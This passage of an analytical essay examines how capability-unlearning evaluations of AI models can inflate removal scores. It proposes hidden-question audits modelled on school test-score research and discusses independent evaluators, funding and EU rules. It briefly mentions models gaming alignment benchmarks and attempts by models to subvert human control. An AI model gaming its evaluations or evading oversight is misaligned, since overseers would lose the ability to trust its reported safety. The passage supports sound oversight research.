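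All three trials covered grades 4, 7 and 8. In the first, random samples of pupils took a separate test that the state was using to try out new questions, with six audit items in each version. The samples were small and the test did not count, so pupils may not have tried hard. In the second, the researchers put audit items into the real state test, but only four in each version. The third was unplanned. The state had lengthened its tests and begun to cover standards it used to ignore, so the researchers treated the questions on those standards as audit items. This gave them more items per pupil and very large samples, but they had no control over the questions.

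The researchers had no data from before coaching began in any of the trials, so they compared groups of pupils. They subtracted each pupil's share of right answers on the audit items from the share on ordinary questions, then checked whether the difference was larger for pupils whose scores were more likely to be inflated. Their main comparison focused on "bubble students", who had scored up to three points below the mark for "proficient" the year before. A school that wants more proficient pupils has the most to gain by drilling this group. Earlier research had found that such pupils made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones.

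### Where the audit worked

Across the trials there were 25 combinations of grade and test version. Koretz and colleagues left 12 of them out of their main results because the difference between the two scores was too unreliable. The other 13 gave clear results in grade 4 and weak ones in grade 8:

| Grade | Versions kept | Was the gap larger for bubble students? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | Yes, in all seven |
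| 7 | 2 | Yes, in both |
| 8 | 4 | In one of the two versions from the second trial, with no clear pattern in the two from the first |

In grade 4, six of the seven results were significant at the 0.001 level. Schools with more bubble students also had larger gaps in three of the four versions from the second and third trials, though not in the first trial. Poverty had the expected effect in the third trial, but this effect was only about a third as large as that of being a bubble student. The grade 4 results were clearest in versions whose audit items stayed within New York's standards, and weaker when items covered content from outside them.

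Most of the grade 7 versions failed because the audit items were hardly any harder than the ordinary questions, which suggests that they did not test anything unfamiliar. The explanation may be different for grade 8 in the third trial. The ordinary questions had become harder that year, and Koretz and colleagues suspect that the state had made the whole test less predictable. If so, there may have been little difference left for an audit to find.

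Several features of the trials made inflation hard to detect. The researchers changed as little as possible between ordinary questions and audit items, to avoid differences that had nothing to do with coaching, and may have made the two too similar. If coaching also helped with the audit items, the gap would understate inflation. The biggest problem was the small number of audit items, because a difference between two scores is much less reliable than the scores themselves. If two scores $N$ and $A$ have the same spread, the reliability of their difference is

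$$\frac{\tfrac12(r_N+r_A)-r_{NA}}{1-r_{NA}}$$

where $r_N$ and $r_A$ are their reliabilities and $r_{NA}$ is the correlation between them. With invented but plausible values of 0.9 for a long test, 0.5 for a few audit items and 0.65 for the correlation, the result is only 0.14. The researchers set their cut-off at 0.05, and only two of the 17 versions in grades 7 and 8 reached 0.10.

This screening could have favoured positive results, since a version where pupils differ in inflation tends to have more reliable differences. But bubble students, or schools with many of them, also showed larger gaps in most of the excluded versions, so the screening probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

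A more serious doubt is that some of the bubble effect could come from being a middling pupil. In grade 4, the audit items were harder than the ordinary questions, and harder questions may lower some pupils' scores more than others' even without coaching. A strong pupil might get 95% of the ordinary questions and 85% of the audit items right, while a middling pupil gets 70% and 50%. The models took account of race, family income and bubble status, but not of last year's score. Koretz and colleagues argue that incidental features of a question should not matter more to one group than another unless teachers have responded to the test. That is reasonable for style items, but less so when the audit items are simply harder.

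### Would an unpredictable test be better?

If predictable questions inflate scores, examiners could try to make the whole test unpredictable instead of adding a few audit items. Koretz and Béguin think this is impractical for schools because it would require many new questions and make tests from different years hard to link. These obstacles are smaller in unlearning. A model can answer thousands of questions quickly, and the original model can take each new test too, so the tests don't need linking questions. Some questions still have to stay hidden, because if the loop has access to each new test before the next round of training, it can reallocate effort to the topics in that test.

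Self-monitoring also offers little to the people who would have to adopt it. In the American system that Koretz and Béguin describe, everyone from teachers to officials wants scores to rise, and an audit can only leave the reported gains unchanged or reduce them. They conclude that adoption would take a change of policy or an independent third party with no stake in the gains. A developer that wants to report successful unlearning has much the same incentive.

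### Hiding questions and concepts from a loop

In a test-and-unlearn loop, a developer could randomly choose which questions and concepts to hide. This would avoid the main weakness of the New York comparison, where the groups differed before anyone coached them. The procedure could have four steps:

1. Someone outside the loop lists the concepts in the target and writes questions on each.
2. A random half of the concepts is hidden completely. For each of the others, a random half of the questions is hidden.
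3. The loop runs for as many rounds as the developer likes, using only the visible questions on the visible concepts.
4. The original model and the finished model both answer all the questions.

The random choice means that the groups should start at about the same accuracy, and the original model's answers show whether they did. In an invented case, it scores 62% on every group:

| Questions | Before | After | Fall in points | Knowledge lost, corrected for guessing |
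|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the loop | 62% | 30% | 32 | 86% |
| Hidden, on visible concepts | 62% | 41% | 21 | 57% |
| On hidden concepts | 62% | 56% | 6 | 16% |

The first two groups cover the same concepts and differ only in whether the loop saw the questions, so the 11-point gap between them is specific to those questions. It could come from coaching or from text too close to their wording. The loop saw no questions from either of the last two groups, so the 15-point gap between them is specific to the concepts it could target. The remaining 6 points are the drop on concepts the loop never saw. This drop could reflect real removal of related knowledge or general damage to the model, and harmless questions in the same format would help tell which.

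Whether the 15 points count as inflation depends on what the developer wants to conclude. For the visible concepts alone, the real fall is about 21 points, so the reported 32 is 11 too high. Over the whole list, half of which was hidden from the loop, the average fall is 13.5 points, so the inflation is 18.5.

The developer would not want to release this model, since it retains most of the knowledge covered by the hidden half. One solution is to run the experiment on one copy of the original model, then run the same loop on another copy with the whole list visible. The developer could use the first run to judge how much of the second run's removal score to believe, and could repeat the experiment with new random splits to see how much the result varies.

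A loop may target only the visible concepts on which the model still does well. Comparing only these targeted concepts with the hidden ones would be unfair, because the model had more knowledge of them left to lose and they may have been chosen partly by luck. The developer should compare all the visible concepts with all the hidden ones. Alternatively, the diagnosing system could first name the concepts it would target, and the developer could then withhold a random half of them from the system that writes the training data. This would suit UNCD-Agent, which passes on only the name of a concept.

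An outside author needs to write the questions, because hiding them from whoever writes the forget text would not remove habits that the questions and the text share. If forget text written without access to the hidden list happens to cover a hidden concept, that is not a leak, and the developer hopes for this kind of spread.

The New York trials suggest that hidden questions should look quite different from the visible ones. Some could be open-ended, and others could avoid naming the subject, like the indirect questions that recovered many facts after RMU. The developer should use these new forms to test the model on both visible and hidden concepts. Otherwise, a difference in scores caused by the form of the questions could be mistaken for an effect of hiding the concepts.

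The hidden questions stay useful only while nobody acts on the results. If the developer tests the model on them after every round and keeps the best version, the questions become part of how the model is selected, unless a program like Thresholdout limits what each test reveals. It is simpler to use the questions once, at the end.

### How many questions and concepts

To compare two equal groups of questions after unlearning, the number needed in each group is roughly

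$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the typical accuracy and $d$ is the difference the developer wants to detect. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With accuracy near 40%, a difference of 10 points requires about 375 questions per group, and one of 5 points about 1,500.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. But a model that knows one fact about a technique is more likely to know others, so ten questions on one concept carry less information than ten questions on ten concepts. With $m$ questions per concept and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers on the same concept, the required number grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For ten questions per concept and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9:

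| Difference to detect | Independent questions per group | Questions per group, ten per concept | Concepts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 375 | about 710 | about 71 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | about 2,850 | about 285 |

The larger numbers apply to the comparison between visible and hidden concepts. The smaller numbers are more accurate for comparing seen and hidden questions on the *same* concepts, because both sets of questions share whatever makes a concept easy or hard, so most of that variation cancels out.

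Koretz and colleagues had plenty of pupils in two of their trials but too few audit items. In unlearning, questions are easy to add, and a shortage of concepts is more likely. If a list has only 14 broad domains and the developer hides seven, then at the same correlation a difference smaller than about 23 points could not be detected reliably, however many questions were added. Hiding individual attack techniques would provide many more units. But techniques from the same domain are closely related, so training on the visible ones would probably affect the hidden ones more than it would affect an unlisted part of the field.

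### When the concept list has gaps

The hidden concepts are a random sample of the list, but the list may not represent the whole field. If it leaves out a fifth of what an attacker could use, the three scores in the example would be 30%, 41% and 56% whether the model had lost all of that fifth or none of it. The 56% on hidden concepts is a reasonable guess for the missing concepts only if they resemble those on the list. They may well differ, since a catalogue of known attacks tends to omit obscure or new methods.

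In New York, the researchers found gaps in the state's standards by comparing them with NAEP and the Massachusetts standards. A developer could similarly ask specialists to draw up a second list of concepts without seeing the first. If the specialists name 80 concepts and 60 of them are on the original list, the other 20 can serve as content audit items, and the original list can be estimated to cover about 75% of the field. That estimate is probably too high, because two groups of experts who learned from the same public reports will tend to overlook the same things.

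## Outside checks in practice: who chooses, pays and publishes

Hiding questions from a test-and-unlearn loop does not make the evaluator independent. A developer can keep questions from its own training team, mark the answers itself and decide whether to publish the result. Li and colleagues kept 122 unpublished biology questions out of training, but the same team wrote the questions, ran the test and reported the score. Conversely, an outside evaluator with no stake in the outcome can rerun a public benchmark that already guided the unlearning, and will get the same inflated score as the developer.

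Hidden questions stop the training from adapting to the test, but an independent examiner is still needed to guard against choices made later, such as which test to report. Suppose a developer runs five equally good audits, each with an independent error of about four points, and publishes only the one with the largest measured drop in capability. By the winner's curse formula, the published removal score will be about 4.7 points too high on average, even if no question leaked.

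### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on examiners comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

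The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

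Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Central payment might have achieved little if plants had still chosen their auditors, or if nobody had repeated the measurements. This matters for AI because current proposals tend to adopt only one or two of the changes.

Repeat measurements would probably transfer best. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a saved model with fixed settings should give nearly the same answers to the same questions. If an evaluator recorded 20 of 1,000 answers wrongly, a second team that reran 200 randomly chosen questions would find at least one error about 99% of the time. Central payment needs an institution to collect and distribute the money, but no new science. Random assignment is harder because it needs several evaluators qualified to do the same job.

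Unlearning evaluations differ from the Gujarat audits in two important ways. Auditors in Gujarat compared a reading with a legal limit, so a false report was easy to define. No such limit exists for the dangerous knowledge that an unlearned model may keep, and a friendly evaluator could report every number truthfully but choose an easy test, which repeat measurements would not catch. The Gujarat plants also had a reason to pollute less because the regulator could penalise them. A more accurate removal score changes nothing unless somebody can delay a release because of it.

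### A commercial case: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, removed cyberattack material from a model's training data to reduce its hacking ability before giving away the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal score is therefore 9.5 points, compared with the 57.5-point rise expected without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The model failed twice as often as it would have without the removal, but it still passed four times out of five. A company trying to exaggerate its success would hardly have published the 33%, which makes the figures more believable.

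Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares a base with its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The test concerned the ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. That ability overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so the model plausibly learned much of it from harmless coding tasks. This would support Lang and colleagues' argument that retraining on cleaned data would not remove the ability to attack computers.

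Unlike unlearning, filtering training data keeps material away from a model that has not yet learned it. Facts a model never saw cannot be hidden in its weights, so filtering avoids the problem that Deeb and Roger's retraining test was designed to find. But filtering the data used in later stages of training does not remove what the base model already learned.

Filtering data before training can be much more durable than removing knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text related to biological threats. The same researchers tested the models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models treated with existing post-training methods could withstand. The models could still use dangerous information if it was in the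 prompt.

OpenAI filtered hazardous chemical and biological material from the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker could achieve. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI ran the tests. The tests measured how dangerous the model could become, not how much the filter had removed.

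Moonshot published its evidence in what Maier calls a launch post rather than a technical report. Maier adds that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights were public. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives that as the release date.

With the public weights, anyone can test whether the finished model scores 81%, try their own questions, or retrain it on hacking material and see how quickly it improves. Checking the 9.5-point drop would also require the version that scored 90.5%, which a company worried about misuse has good reason to keep private. Outside checks of unlearning face the same obstacle, because the original model is more dangerous than the unlearned one.

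### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some evaluators can now see models that the public cannot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that would work inside OpenAI.

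Each company chose its own evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of terms at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each staff member |
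| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models, selected tests and records, for six weeks |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and bars results on internal-only models |
| Main subject | Risk assessments | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception |

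OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused, and can send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

If the original model had never left the company, the ban on publishing results for internal-only models would stop an evaluator from publishing that model's score. The evaluator could publish only the score after unlearning, so readers would learn how much the model could still do but not how much capability the developer had removed.

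Redactions have already limited what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, a broader power than the set categories in the table. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material.

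Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from omissions noted in the text. A removal score should also be easier to publish than evidence about research speed, since two percentages and a margin of error reveal little that a competitor could use.

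The evaluators can publish conclusions that a company may not like. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

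Critics mainly complain that OpenAI's programme gives narrow access and falls short of an earlier promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

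Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some serious risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, so a test just before release comes too late. This argument only partly applies to unlearning. The final version is the right one to test for whether a released model still has dangerous knowledge. But an evaluator who wanted to measure score inflation would also need the original model, the questions that guided the loop and the forget set. Someone who saw only the final model could not tell whether a test question was really new.

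### Who pays

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least \$1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's announcement says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

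This is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where the company being examined also chose and paid the examiner. It is not identical, because Accenture has many other clients and a reputation to protect, and there is no evidence that it has misreported anything. But Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, and Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially.

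METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it used free tokens from Anthropic. Transluce is likewise accepting no payment from OpenAI, which is covering the computing costs.

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on it in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

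The point about authority seems stronger than the one about social ties. Social ties might soften an evaluator's judgment, but METR's partial disagreement over the warning threshold suggests that they have not prevented dissent. A company's power to end access resembles a plant's power to hire a different auditor next year. Random assignment took that power away from plants in Gujarat, and neither company's agreements do anything comparable. Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as the target date for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

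### Is capability removal in scope?

None of these agreements specifically covers capability removal. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, limits the first assessments to "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert human control, and METR will look for misbehaviour in a large training run. Anthropic's arrangements are broader. METR's risk assessments could include a check on removed knowledge, and SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, specialises in biological risks.

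Older programmes are more relevant to unlearning. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments of GPT-5 in areas including laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. Such tests measure what a model can do, whatever the developer did to limit it. They could show that an unlearned model was still dangerous, but not how much the unlearning had removed.

### What European rules require

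The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require an outsider to do it. Companies can voluntarily sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test such models for severe risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons.

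The Code lets a company skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already found safe.

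The second exception could let an unlearned model with an inflated removal score avoid the outside evaluation that might have exposed the inflation. One condition of the exception is that the new model scores no higher than the safe one on short benchmarks relevant to the risk, and an inflated score could help a model meet that condition. The other conditions offer some protection, because the company must also have no reason to expect new dangers from the model.

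The Code lets companies choose and pay their evaluators, much as in Gujarat before the experiment. But under the Act itself, the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so if a company's information is insufficient or there are signs of a serious risk. The developer would not choose these examiners, and the Commission can impose penalties, two of the features that mattered in Gujarat. However, this power is meant for investigations, not routine checks before every release.

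### Secure questions, scarce experts and secret results

A good test of dangerous knowledge is somewhat dangerous itself, because questions about how to make a pathogen more harmful can give hints to people who would misuse them. Li and colleagues withdrew some of their questions for this reason. Each outside evaluator that holds such questions is another place they can leak from. Attackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026 somebody stole a key to its account for public AI models and spent its credits, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but describes both incidents as near misses.

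Questions can also leak to the developer. METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment, and OpenAI will supply the devices for Transluce's staff. This protects the company's secrets, but an evaluator who runs hidden questions on the developer's machines may leave a record of them there. That does little harm if the questions are used only for one final test. If the developer plans more unlearning afterwards, the agreement should bar it from reading the records, or the evaluator should write new questions for the next test.

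People who can write and mark such questions are rare. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, and METR appears on both companies' lists of evaluators. With so few groups, each with its own speciality, random assignment would often send the wrong experts. A pool of individual specialists might work better. A central body could draw several biologists at random to write questions and have a permanent team run the test.

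Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. In unlearning, that software could include a search tool. Even if unlearning has removed information about how an attack works, the model might retrieve it through search and use it, as O'Brien and colleagues' finding about information in the prompt suggests.

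Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone must rely on opaque judgment, and notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Hiding a test makes it harder to game, but if an evaluator reports that a model failed 300 secret questions, the public has to trust that the questions were good.

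Several measures would reduce that problem without revealing questions still in use. The evaluator could publish the list of topics, the scores of the original model and some well-known models, and a few harmless sample questions. Before the test, it could also post a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. A second evaluator with suitable security could then inspect the set, confirm that it matches the fingerprint and rerun part of it. Once questions are no longer in use, the evaluator could publish the less hazardous ones so that other researchers could see whether they had been fair.
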